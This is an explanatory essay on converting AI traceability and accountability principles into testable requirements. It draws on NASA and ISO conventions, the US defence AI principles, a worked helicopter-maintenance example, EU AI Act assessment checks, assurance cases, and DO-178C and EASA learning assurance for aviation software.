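# Turning Traceability and Accountability Principles into Testable Requirements for AI Systems

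## What principles, requirements and verification are

Armed forces, regulators and companies have adopted principles for artificial intelligence (AI), which often say that AI systems should be traceable and that human beings should remain accountable for what the systems do. A principle in this sense is a general statement of what a system or an organisation ought to be like, such as "Humans remain accountable for the system". It has no stated condition for passing or failing, so two honest people can look at the same system and disagree over whether it complies. In engineering, a requirement states what a system or process shall do, with a condition that someone can find met or unmet. For example, an engineer can check the requirement "The stop command halts the system within two seconds" by pressing stop and timing how long the system takes to halt.

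Most of the principles date from 2019 to 2021. An expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines in April 2019. It called its seven items "requirements", but by the engineer's definition they are principles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, agreed on AI principles in May 2019, with accountability among them. In the United States, the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* (2019) recommended that the Defense Department's use of AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, spent twelve months on the text, with two public listening sessions and 13 meetings of a working group that included representatives of partner countries. The Department adopted its own version of the five principles in February 2020, and NATO followed with its own principles in October 2021.

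### What makes a requirement testable

NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for its engineers, gives three verbs fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a goal, and "will" a fact or a declaration of purpose. The Defense Innovation Board's AI principles are goals by this convention because they use "should", as in "Human beings should exercise appropriate levels of judgment". NASA also lists "appropriate" as an unverifiable term, along with "adequate", "sufficient", "safe" and "robust".

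This is not a defect in a principle, because the board meant its five principles to guide action and expected that one would override another in some contexts. An acceptable set of requirements, however, contains no conflicts, according to the glossary of NASA's *System Engineering Handbook*.

The stop command looks precise, but it is not yet a finished requirement. Suppose the system is an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands and using other software. A tester would need to settle five things:

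- the subject: the agent alone, or also the jobs it has started on other machines;
- the observable condition: whether "halts" means that the agent issues no new commands, or that the running ones have ended;
- the threshold: two seconds, but counted from the operator's click or from the moment a server receives it;
- the setting: an idle agent, or one with fifty jobs running over a slow network;
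- the method: who measures, with what, and how many times.

A fuller version might read: "With up to 50 jobs running, the agent shall end every job it has started within 2.0 seconds of the operator's click, in each of 200 timed trials." ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the international standard on requirements, defines a requirement as expressing a need together with its constraints and conditions. It defines a condition as "a circumstance or event under which a requirement applies".

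The principle does not set the number, and NASA advises engineers to ask what the worst result would be if they doubled or tripled a tolerance. Allowing six seconds instead of two would probably do no harm if the agent drafts letters, but could mean losing thousands of files if it is deleting them. The checklist also recommends positive statements over "shall not", which is awkward for AI because many of the worries are about things a system must never do. To verify "the agent shall not exceed its permissions", a tester would have to look everywhere for a violation. "The access filter shall reject every command that is not on the approved list" gives the tester one place to look, although it covers less.

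NASA also keeps people's duties out of product requirements. A sentence that begins "The operator shall" almost always describes an operation and belongs in another document. Duties of people and organisations therefore need a different instrument, the process control. This is an organisational measure, such as a documented review, and an auditor checks whether it exists and whether people follow it. An example is "The release manager shall sign the test report before each deployment." An auditor can find the signature but will have more difficulty establishing whether the manager read the report.

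Precise requirements can lose part of what a principle means. Kroll (2020), in *A Path towards Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts rules with standards in the legal sense. "You must be at least 35 years old to become president" is a rule, which anyone can apply quickly and with the same result. "You must be sufficiently mature" is a standard, which takes judgment to apply. The rule is easier to check, but age is only a proxy for maturity, and a mature 34-year-old fails. Two seconds is a similar proxy for human control. Kroll suggests that some norms are better left unspecified and managed through oversight and review. On that view, a principle that is hard to convert into requirements may be working as intended.

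### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a requirement is met. NASA's *Product Verification* recognises four methods, and "testable" in the loose sense covers all of them.

Inspection means looking at the item a requirement applies to. If a safety pin must carry a red flag with the words "Remove Before Flight", an inspector looks at the flag. The item can also be a document or record, so checking a process control is a form of inspection.

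Analysis uses models and calculation, generally because no finished product exists to try out. An engineer could add up the longest delays between the stop button and the agent, say 0.3 seconds for the network, 0.9 for a queue and 0.5 for shutting down the jobs. If those figures are accurate, the total of 1.7 seconds is within the limit.

In a demonstration, somebody uses the product to show that it meets the requirement, without collecting detailed data. NASA's example is a pilot who performs flight tasks in a cockpit mock-up to show that every control is within reach.

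A test also involves using the product, but under controlled conditions and with measurements. It is the most expensive of the four methods, and it yields data only at discrete points. If the agent passes all 200 timed trials, and the trials are independent and typical of use, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Showing that failures are rarer than this takes far more trials, and eventually testing becomes impractical. A single system would need about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours of operation. The ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017) vocabulary of software and systems engineering takes feasibility into account, defining a requirement as testable to the extent that someone can design an "objective and feasible test" of it.

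NASA runs its verification programme once, no matter how many copies it builds, as long as the design does not change. An AI service does not meet that condition if its provider updates it every few weeks.

Validation is checking that the requirements, once met, give users and the public what they need. In NASA's terms, verification answers "Was the end product realized right?" and validation answers "Was the right end product realized?" Engineers usually verify in a controlled environment, while validation calls for typical users and realistic conditions. Validation can fail even after every verification has passed. For example, the agent may stop in 1.4 seconds, well inside the limit, but leave a database half-written because it was in the middle of a transfer. Or the operators may never press the button because they don't notice that anything is wrong. According to a note in the ISO/IEC/IEEE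 vocabulary, a system can meet its stated requirements and still be unsuitable for the people who operate it.

Usage varies. One of the five senses of "validation" in that vocabulary is evaluation against specified requirements, which is nearly the definition of verification. A supplier that says it has "validated" a system may therefore mean either validation or verification.

Engineers also apply both words to the requirements themselves, before any product exists. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard on requirements defines requirements verification as confirming that the statements are well-formed, and requirements validation as confirming that they define the system the stakeholders intended. For AI principles, validation matters more, because a team can verify that every accountability requirement is well-formed and still have left out what the principle was meant to achieve.

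### The several meanings of traceability

"Traceability" is a harder word, because people use it for at least four things.

Development traceability consists of two-way links between requirements, design, code or model, and test results. An engineer can follow them up from a requirement to the need it came from, or down to the parts and tests that depend on it. Provenance is a record of where a thing came from and what it was derived from. A model's provenance covers its training data and any earlier model the developers started with. An event log is a time-ordered record of what a system received and did while in use, including the instructions people gave it. Attribution links an act to the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acted.

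Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records. The event log records the command and the time. Development traceability lets an investigator find the requirement on deletion and any tests that covered it. The provenance record shows which model the developers built the agent on, and attribution identifies whose instruction the agent was carrying out. A company can have any one of these without the others and still call itself traceable.

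The official vocabulary does little to prevent this, because it uses one root word for event logs, development traceability and provenance. Within four consecutive entries, ISO/IEC/IEEE define a "trace" as, among other things, a record of a program's execution, "traceability" as a relationship between products of the development process, and "traceable" as "having components whose origin can be determined".

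Two widely used standards differ even more sharply on traceability. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a software life cycle standard, currently defines it as the "degree to which a relationship can be established" among items such as requirements, parts of the system, verifications and tasks (quoted in Azarang, 2026, *From Traceability to Justifiability*). Item SA-8(22) of SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is about tracing security-relevant actions "to the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken" (reproduced on myctrl.tools' *Accountability And Traceability* page). This requires the system to identify that entity uniquely, record the sequence of actions, and protect the record from unauthorised access and alteration.

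A software firm could satisfy the 12207 definition before its product had any users, and an operator could satisfy NIST's SA-8(22) with code that nobody had linked to a requirement. SA-8(22) also covers only security-relevant actions, so it may not apply to an agent that gives a patient bad advice without breaking any access rule. Because the 12207 definition is a matter of degree, it can't be passed or failed until somebody adds a threshold, such as that every requirement links to at least one test result.

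Azarang, an independent researcher, points out that links only show how things relate, so a release can have complete links to a test it failed. Azarang uses "justifiability" for the separate question of whether the evidence available at the time warranted the release, and notes that only a check of this kind can return a "no".

### Accountability

Records matter to accountability because somebody may later have to answer for what they contain. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens defines the term narrowly because, if it covered every kind of good governance, nobody could establish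 whether a given official is subject to it. He was writing about the European Union, but the same reasoning applies to AI systems.

In the deleted-records case, the actor would be the company that deployed the agent, or a manager there, and the forum might be a data protection authority, but the agent is neither. Kroll likewise writes that responsibility ties actions to consequences for "people, not machines". If the company only publishes its logs, that is transparency. Bovens regards transparency as a precondition of accountability rather than a form of it, because no particular forum has to examine what the company publishes.

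Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of facing them distinguishes being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". Consequences only need to be possible, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot enforce a finding and relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

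Responsibility and liability both differ from accountability. Responsibility means being in charge of a task or an outcome. An on-call engineer is responsible for the agent whether or not anyone ever asks about it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. A forum can impose it as a consequence, but a firm can also settle a claim through its insurer without explaining anything. Bovens notes that French, Spanish, German and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability", which complicates principles that international bodies mean to apply across languages.

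In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes two meanings of the term. Accountability can be a virtue, meaning a standard for judging how public actors behave, or a mechanism, meaning an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. The principle "Humans remain accountable" can express either. An auditor can at least look for the parts of a mechanism, such as a named actor, that actor's duty to answer and a forum with powers, though how much their presence proves is disputed.

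Timing is also a practical problem, because verification mostly happens before release and a forum asks its questions afterwards. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what a court or an investigator will need to know and build the system to record it.

Aviation, medical devices and defence are useful comparisons because they have long experience with both halves of that problem. Aircraft makers show certification authorities how software requirements connect to code and tests, and investigators read the flight recorders after a crash. Medical device makers must track versions and report serious injuries to a regulator. Armed forces adopted AI principles as policy early, and an officer in a chain of command knows beforehand who will ask for an explanation. But these practices were developed for equipment whose behaviour people had specified in advance. A learned component gets its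 behaviour from training on data, so there may be no line of code to which an engineer can trace a particular decision.

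## Breaking a principle into requirements that can pass or fail

An engineer can turn a principle into requirements in five steps: identify the duty, split it into sub-duties, attach an observable condition and a threshold to each, choose a verification method, and record what the resulting requirements leave out.

A well-known precedent comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have a duty to respect people's autonomy, but nobody can check that directly. The Atlantic Council report *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021) describes how medicine made this duty usable. Informed consent became the main way to do this, and it has three conditions: disclosure of the relevant information, comprehension, and a decision free of undue influence. Review boards and hospital ethics committees then worked out procedures for each condition, and these differ between emergency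 medicine and ordinary clinical practice.

The threshold is the easiest part of a requirement to leave out. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) gives sample entries for a hypothetical hiring platform. One is "The system must comply with EU AI Act requirements", which is worded as a requirement but doesn't specify anything to test. Another calls for a plain-language explanation with each decision. A tester could count the decisions that lack an explanation, but would need a measure of plain language to test the explanations themselves. The entries are only illustrations in a short vision paper, which argues that this kind of translation "remains underexplored".

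### The "traceable" principle, step by step

The U.S. Department of Defense published its adopted wording in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* in February 2020. Under the "traceable" principle, the Department will develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development processes and its operational methods. This includes "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". The principle is not yet a requirement under NASA's convention because it uses the verb "will".

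The system in the following example and all its numbers are invented. A model reads engine sensor data from 60 military helicopters and recommends which ones to inspect before their next flight.

Breaking down the principle includes identifying the duty. The Department must ensure that certain people understand the system, and the documents are a means to that end. A team that starts with the documents, which are easier to specify, may finish without considering the people.

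**The principle can be split into sub-duties.** In 2019, the Defense Innovation Board recommended that development include datasheets recording how a dataset's creators collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and when people should stop using it. For deployment, it suggested querying the system automatically with hypothetical cases, reviewing its performance after missions, and logging who used it and for what purpose. Together, these recommendations and the principle's own wording give six sub-duties for the helicopter model.

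**Attach a condition and a threshold, and choose a method.** The table does both.

| Sub-duty | Requirement | Pass condition | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | The release package shall contain a datasheet for every training dataset. | Every file that the training program opened appears in a datasheet that gives its source, dates, labelling method and permitted uses. | Inspection |
| Design documents | Every software requirement shall link to a design component and a test result, and every component shall link back to a requirement. | A database query finds no unlinked item. | Inspection |
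| Auditable methods | The archive shall contain everything an outside engineer needs to rebuild the model. | An engineer from another team rebuilds it within ten working days, and the copy agrees with the released model on at least 99 per cent of 5,000 stored cases. | Test |
| Records of operation | The system shall record the user, stated purpose, model version, sensor readings and recommendation for every query. | In 500 scripted queries, all five fields match the script. | Test |
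| Behaviour over time | The system shall rerun 300 fixed cases every week and send an alert if more than three recommendations change. | Testers install a model that differs on four of the cases, and the next weekly run produces an alert. | Test |
| Understanding | The system shall refuse access to any maintenance officer who has not scored at least 16 out of 20 in the past year on an exam about the model's limits. | All 50 test accounts without a valid score fail to log in, and all 50 with one succeed. | Test |

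The requirement on design documents resembles NASA's *SWE-052*, under which the project manager "shall perform, record, and maintain bi-directional traceability" between listed items. NASA's rule is a process control because it puts a duty on a person, while the version in the table puts the condition on the links themselves. NASA requires links between requirements and verifications for every class of software in the rule, but links between design and code only for classes A to C. The links back from components reveal parts that nobody asked for. Azarang quotes a definition that covers this, in which traceability is the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing".

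The rebuilt model has to agree on only 99 per cent of cases because training the same model twice on the same data often gives slightly different results. A model that keeps learning in service could be impossible to rebuild. The Defense Innovation Board concedes that nobody can trace all the data such a model learns from, and proposes hypothetical cases as a partial replacement. Their results at least give a history of how the system behaved. The helicopter model does not learn in service, so a changed answer to a fixed case would mean somebody had altered the model, its settings or the software around it.

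As with the stop command, the system could pass every trial and still fail on up to about 0.6 per cent of queries. The test also can't show that the purposes are true, because the system stores whatever the user types, including "work".

The exam requirement is weaker than it looks. An officer who would get 70 per cent of all possible questions right has about a 24 per cent chance of scoring 16 or more on a random set of 20. With three attempts and fresh questions each time, the chance rises to about 56 per cent. Allowing retakes therefore loosens the requirement even though its wording stays the same. The pass condition in the table misses this because it covers only the login.

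### Words with no counterpart in the list

For the fifth step, the engineer goes back to the principle and compares its words with the requirements.

A required score of 16 out of 20 leaves out the word "appropriate". The Defense Innovation Board had a reason for using such words. Its discussion of human judgment quotes a 2016 statement by the US delegation to talks on autonomous weapons. The delegation chose "appropriate" because no "one-size-fits-all" standard exists for the correct level of human judgment, which depends on the weapon's functions, its surroundings and how the operator interacts with it. A single passing score is a one-size-fits-all standard, and 16 may be too low for an officer who decides whether a helicopter flies and higher than necessary for one who orders spare parts.

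Only the exam tests "understanding". An officer may remember for the exam that the model is unreliable below minus 20 degrees and still trust it at that temperature. The list also does not guarantee that anybody knows why the model flags one engine and clears another. An outside engineer could rebuild the model and match the original on every stored case without learning why.

The list narrows "relevant personnel" to maintenance officers. The board's 2019 draft said "technical experts", so the Department widened the group when it adopted the principle. The datasheets, links and archive mainly serve engineers. The list omits pilots, although they fly the aircraft that the model clears. It also omits commanders and legal advisers, though the board wrote that both need an appropriate understanding of the technologies under their authority.

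"Transparent" is only partly covered, because a datasheet can be complete and still baffle the people who need it.

A useful record of these omissions includes the reason for each one, the person who accepted it and a date for reviewing it. An entry might read: "Pilots' understanding of the model is not covered because pilots do not use the system. The programme manager accepted this omission. The next review is due in 12 months, or after the first wrongly cleared engine." Without such an entry, a later reader who sees six passes could reasonably conclude that the system meets the whole principle.

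### Published translations

Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) applies a similar method to many principles at once. Kroll examined how AI principles and policy documents from around the world express traceability, and distilled from them a set of requirements for software systems. He then mapped the requirements to the tools, techniques and procedures available to meet them, and identified the gaps. This mapping is a useful addition to the five steps because a requirement can have a clear pass condition that no existing technique can satisfy. An example might be a requirement that the helicopter model give the true cause of every recommendation.

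Kroll's idea of traceability is also broader than the table's. It includes how a system was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains the system's behaviour. The helicopter system records each user's purpose, but nothing in the list records why the Department wanted the model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines traceability more narrowly, as the ability to reconstruct which artefacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. This definition is easier to test because an assessor can pick a date and ask for the reconstruction.

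#### Controls and tests under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used for credit scoring and recruitment. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts these duties into eleven groups. Seven follow the European expert group's 2019 guidelines, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The paper divides the groups into 48 sub-requirements and attaches 66 checks, most drawn from standards, audit manuals or the research literature.

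They class each check as a control or a test. Controls are process-based measures, such as governance structures, documentation and organisational safeguards, so they largely correspond to process controls. Tests are empirical evaluations of a system's behaviour or properties under specified conditions. Counting the entries in their tables gives this result:

| Group | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
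| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 2 | 5 |
| The other seven groups | 35 | 8 |
| Total | 53 | 13 |

The entries on human oversight and record-keeping include checks that a tester could carry out. The first oversight check is to confirm that an operator can take control of the system "at any time during operation". A tester can try this in the same way as the stop command. The record-keeping group includes a check that a logging system is in place, and a tester could feed in known events and compare them with the log. Another entry covers whether earlier versions can be reproduced, so a tester could ask for the system as it stood on a certain day and run it.

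The zeros come partly from the definitions. Buscemi and colleagues write that controls "establish accountability and traceability", while testing provides empirical evidence of compliance, so a check on accountability is almost automatically a control. The distinction between controls and tests is also applied inconsistently. "Check that data is encrypted" counts as a test, but the check on manual override has the same form and counts as a control.

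Other oversight checks are harder to turn into tests. Operators' ability to supervise a system and intervene when necessary depends on their attention, workload and training, which can't be tested by pressing a button.

The label can affect what an assessor accepts, because a document may satisfy a control. In a case study, the researchers apply their checks to software that detects cyberattacks on vehicle networks at the Swedish manufacturer Scania. For manual override, they record that engineers and operators can override the software's decisions and reclassify labels "during development", whereas the original check concerned control during operation. Since Scania's system is still under analysis and testing, this may be all that anyone can show so far. But a reader who saw only the completed table could miss the difference, which a test with a pass condition would have exposed.

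Few of the 66 checks contain a threshold. In most, the assessor has to "confirm", "verify" or "assess whether" something is true. Buscemi and colleagues offer the checks as a reference for others to extend and explicitly allow for different decompositions, so an assessor who reclassified manual override as a test would be using the mapping as intended.

#### Levels of transparency for different people

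The phrase "relevant personnel" covers people who need to understand different things. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, dealt with a similar problem in IEEE 7001-2021, its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each level from 1 to 5 has a written definition, and the assessor determines whether the property it describes is "demonstrably present". The published standard keeps five levels for each group, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

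These groups have quite different needs. A person living with a care robot might want to ask it "why did you do that?" and, at a higher level, what it would do if they fell. At the lowest level, a safety certifier needs documents that show how the maker verified and validated the system. Higher levels may require source code and whatever else the certifier needs to repeat that work, including details of the training data and its provenance.

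Level 1 generally describes what well-designed systems already offered when the committee wrote the draft. Each higher level is harder to meet, and some required solutions that were still being researched. A buyer can therefore use the scale to specify a new system as well as to assess an existing one. For the helicopter model, the Department could set one level for pilots and a higher one for accident investigators. To do so, it would have to decide who the relevant personnel are.

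People still have to use judgment to choose the levels and to decide whether a system meets the definitions, which describe qualities that assessors can disagree about. For example, the draft defines transparency partly as information in a form "meaningful to the stakeholder", and a pilot and an engineer may disagree about what is meaningful. The levels are also ranks rather than measurements, so averaging a 4 for investigators with a 1 for users makes no sense.

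### Assurance cases

Some properties are too broad for any one test or level to settle. One example is whether maintenance officers understand the helicopter model well enough to overrule it when it is wrong. For such properties, engineers can write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Safety engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail have used this approach for decades. The case starts with a claim, supports it with evidence, and includes an argument for why the evidence is good enough. A fragment for the helicopter model might look like this:

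- **Claim:** At this base, maintenance officers overrule the model when it wrongly clears an engine.
- **Argument:** They will do so if they know when the model is unreliable, can recognise a wrong clearance from the sensor readings, and are free to ground the aircraft.
- **Evidence that they know:** every officer's exam score from the past year.
- **Evidence that they recognise errors:** a trial in which 30 officers each saw ten wrong clearances among 200 correct ones, and overruled 276 of the 300 wrong ones.
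- **Evidence that they are free to act:** a standing order, and six months of records in which no commander reversed a grounding.
- **Assumption:** the faults in the trial resemble those that occur in service.

A reviewer can now object to particular parts. The officers knew they were in a trial and may have looked harder than usual. Commanders may have reversed no groundings only because the base had aircraft to spare in those six months. The reviewer may also ask whether 92 per cent is enough, given that the officers missed 24 wrong clearances. If the supplier replaces the model, the base has to collect new exam scores and trial results, because the existing ones concern the old model.

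A requirement passes or fails, while an assurance case ends with a reviewer judging whether the argument is good enough. An assurance case can therefore accommodate a word like "appropriate", since the reviewer can ask for more where more is at stake. The Defense Innovation Board similarly said that assurance in general should depend on the mission, and that less, or even none, may be necessary where no one's life, well-being or property is at risk.

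A serious weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved, and they choose the evidence. A long, well-organised case can hide the fact that nobody looked for the officers who did not overrule the model. The method therefore depends on a reviewer with the time, skill and independence to look for what is missing, and a busy approval office may not have one.

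### When the substitute replaces the duty

The main objection to this approach is that a testable requirement tends to replace the duty it stood for. For example, once a contract depends on the exam, the base will train officers to pass it.

*Translating EU AI Act Transparency Requirements into Software Engineering Specifications* (Almentero, Sousa and colleagues, 2026) contains examples of requirements that can be met without serving their purpose, although it was not written to show this. The paper translates Article 13 of the Act, which requires clear instructions for use for high-risk systems, into nine requirements for a credit-scoring system. The guide to interpreting the system's output must score at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, a formula based on the length of sentences and words, so a false guide written in short sentences and words would pass. The disclosure of known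 limitations must include at least three documented scenarios, so a supplier that knew of ten could stop at three. The duty to describe the system's accuracy becomes a duty to report on performance at least quarterly, measured by the number of reports and not by whether their figures are correct.

Almentero and colleagues stress that their thresholds are illustrative and unvalidated. They also concede that some provisions of Article 13 remain "technically indeterminate" because they depend on the context of use and on how courts interpret the law. They recommend organisational governance alongside the technical requirements for these provisions.

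But people can criticise and revise an explicit substitute. The weaknesses in the credit-scoring metrics are easy to find because the researchers published a matrix that links each legal duty to its metric. A critic has much less to examine if a supplier merely declares its guide "understandable". A supplier acting in bad faith can also claim to have met a vague duty without doing anything.

This reply has some support from medicine, where informed consent is decades old and the profession is still refining it as new problems arise. The Atlantic Council concludes from this that organisations cannot put a principle into practice "once and then move on". Its own account of consent also substitutes an easier check for a harder one, because the comprehension condition concerns whether the information comes in a form that people can understand, not whether they did understand it. Review boards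 and ethicists therefore also have to work out what level of understanding is enough.

The reply is convincing only where somebody revises the requirements. Medicine has standing committees for this, while a defence contract might fix a pass mark of 16 out of 20 for ten years. Critics also need to see the requirements, which may be classified or commercially confidential. The principle has to stay in force alongside the requirements, because otherwise there is nothing to judge them against. Suppose the model wrongly clears an engine, and the officer who accepted its recommendation had scored 19 out of 20 on the exam. Everyone did their duty under the requirements, but the principle, if it still applies, gives the base good reason to doubt its exam.

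## Tracing requirements through development: aviation software and learned models

In the helicopter model, every software requirement had to link to a design component and a test result. Makers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a much stricter version of this rule. The American standards body RTCA published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues the same text as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly.

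### How DO-178C makes links checkable

Engineers first assess what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The worst effect determines the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent checker | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
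| B | Hazardous, such as fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is at most one in a billion flight hours, which no test programme could confirm. DO-178C therefore assigns no failure rate to software and relies on evidence of how people specified, wrote and verified it.

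An objective is a short statement that a reviewer can judge to be satisfied or not, for example that the source code is traceable to the low-level requirements. If an objective requires independence, someone other than the author must check the work. At level C, the five objectives that require independence all concern quality assurance, so programmers may test their own code.

The links start from the aircraft system's requirements. Developers turn these into high-level requirements, which describe what the software does, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly. Each low-level requirement links to the code that implements it, and requirements at both levels link to test cases and their results. If a design choice creates a requirement that doesn't trace to any requirement above it, the developer has to justify it and pass it to the people who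 assess the system's safety.

At level D, the developer doesn't have to trace the code at all, and the links stop at the high-level requirements.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Testers write the tests from the requirements and only then measure coverage. If they wrote the tests by reading the code, they could reach full coverage whether or not the code met the requirements.

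### One requirement and one unwanted branch

Suppose a low-level requirement reads: "The software shall sound the gear warning when the landing gear is not locked down and either the aircraft is below 800 feet or the flaps are in the landing position." A programmer implements it like this:

```
if (gear_unlocked && (below_800_ft || flaps_landing)) {
    sound_warning();
}
```

A tester derives four cases from the requirement:

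| Test | Gear unlocked | Below 800 feet | Flaps in landing position | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Warning |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Silence |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Silence |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Warning |

Test 1 alone executes every statement, which is enough coverage for level C. Tests 1 and 2 together make the decision evaluate to both true and false, as level B requires. But both tests would pass even if the programmer had reversed the flap reading, because the other two conditions determine the result.

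Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that changing each condition alone can change the result. Tests 1 and 2 do this for the gear, 1 and 3 for the altitude, and 3 and 4 for the flaps. A reversed flap reading would fail tests 3 and 4. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests.

Suppose the programmer finds the warning annoying in the workshop and adds a branch that skips it when a maintenance switch is on. No requirement covers the switch, so all four tests leave it off and pass. But the coverage report shows a statement that never ran. The team has to find out whether a test or requirement is missing, the code belongs to another configuration, or the code should not exist. In this case, the branch links to no requirement, so the team deletes it.

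The programmer could also have hidden the shortcut inside the decision by adding `&& !maintenance_switch`. Every statement would run and the decision would evaluate to both true and false, so level B coverage would be complete. MC/DC would expose the shortcut, because no pair of tests shows the switch changing the result. At lower levels, the team would depend on a reviewer noticing it.

All of this is verification, which checks the software against its requirements but not whether those requirements are correct. If the required altitude should have been 1,000 feet, every link and test would repeat the mistake. Similarly, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software carried out a badly conceived function.

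### Where a learned component breaks the chain

A landing system could work out an aircraft's position by using a neural network to find the four corners of the runway in a camera image. Engineers can write a high-level requirement for the network's accuracy, but they can't write the low-level requirements because nobody knows how to specify in detail which patterns of pixels make a runway corner. Instead, they train the network on example images, which produces millions of numbers called weights.

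The network still runs on ordinary code, which multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. A developer can trace and test that code under DO-178C, but doing so provides little evidence about how the network behaves. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would not change the coverage.

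Individual weights can't be traced like lines of code either. Each weight helps process nearly every image, and no one can name the requirement it serves. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, another standards body, has reached the same conclusion. Its slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the weights as a low-level design "developed by the machine" that is "not directly traceable to functional needs".

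Randomness does not normally explain the problem for a runway network with fixed weights, because the network normally gives the same answer to the same image. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of such models as "neither random nor unpredictable". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that two-way tracing assumes deterministic behaviour, and that a model which samples its output may answer the same input differently each time. This is true of many language models.

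More seriously, with a learned model, passing one test no longer shows that the system will handle many similar cases. The gear warning contains a single comparison with 800 feet, so an engineer can determine how it behaves at every altitude from a few tests around that value. Even if the runway network finds the corners from 3,000 metres away in light haze, nothing in its structure guarantees that it will find them from 3,050 metres.

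### Learning assurance

EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which extends the existing methods to cover training. The main source is an EASA concept paper, the second issue of which came out in March 2024. Learning assurance aims to provide confidence that a trained model will perform adequately on operational data it was not trained on, and be robust in all foreseeable conditions.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. According to EASA, a joint research project with industry in 2020 adapted the V into a W for machine learning. In the first half of the W, developers write requirements for the learned component, collect and check data, train the model and verify it. In the second half, they convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware, verify the converted version and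 test it against the original requirements. The second verification is necessary because avionics computers are less powerful than the machines used for training, and the conversion can change the model's output slightly.

The process depends on the operational design domain (ODD), a description of the conditions in which the learned component has to work. For the runway network, it might cover distances from 300 to 5,000 metres, visibility above five kilometres, and daylight. EASA asks developers to trace each ODD parameter to the matching operating condition of the whole system, where one exists. The ODD may be narrower than the system's conditions, for instance if the network needs better weather than the aircraft. It can also include parameters that matter only to the component, such as the camera's contrast or blur from vibration. The range of one parameter can depend on another, so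 the permitted distance might shrink as visibility falls.

Requirements on the data come next. Developers have to specify, among other things:

- where the data come from and how people label them;
- how accurate and how finely resolved they are;
- how to trace them from their origin through every processing step;
- how complete and representative each dataset is;
- how independent the training, validation and test sets are from one another.

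These requirements serve much of the purpose of the low-level requirements. Developers trace each requirement to the ODD rather than to code, then trace the ODD to the data, and the data through a recorded training run to a particular set of weights. They show how well the test data cover the ODD instead of measuring structural coverage.

EASA also wants a quantified bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data. Theoretical bounds for large networks are often too loose to be useful, so developers rely heavily on testing.

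The first links in this chain are still poorly defined. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into an operational design domain (ODD) and then into a network, or on keeping those steps traceable.

### What is in force in late 2026

Neither the European Union nor the United States has an aviation rule in force that regulators wrote specifically for learned components.

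| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| DO-178C / ED-12C | In use for conventional airborne software |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Published guidance, not binding |
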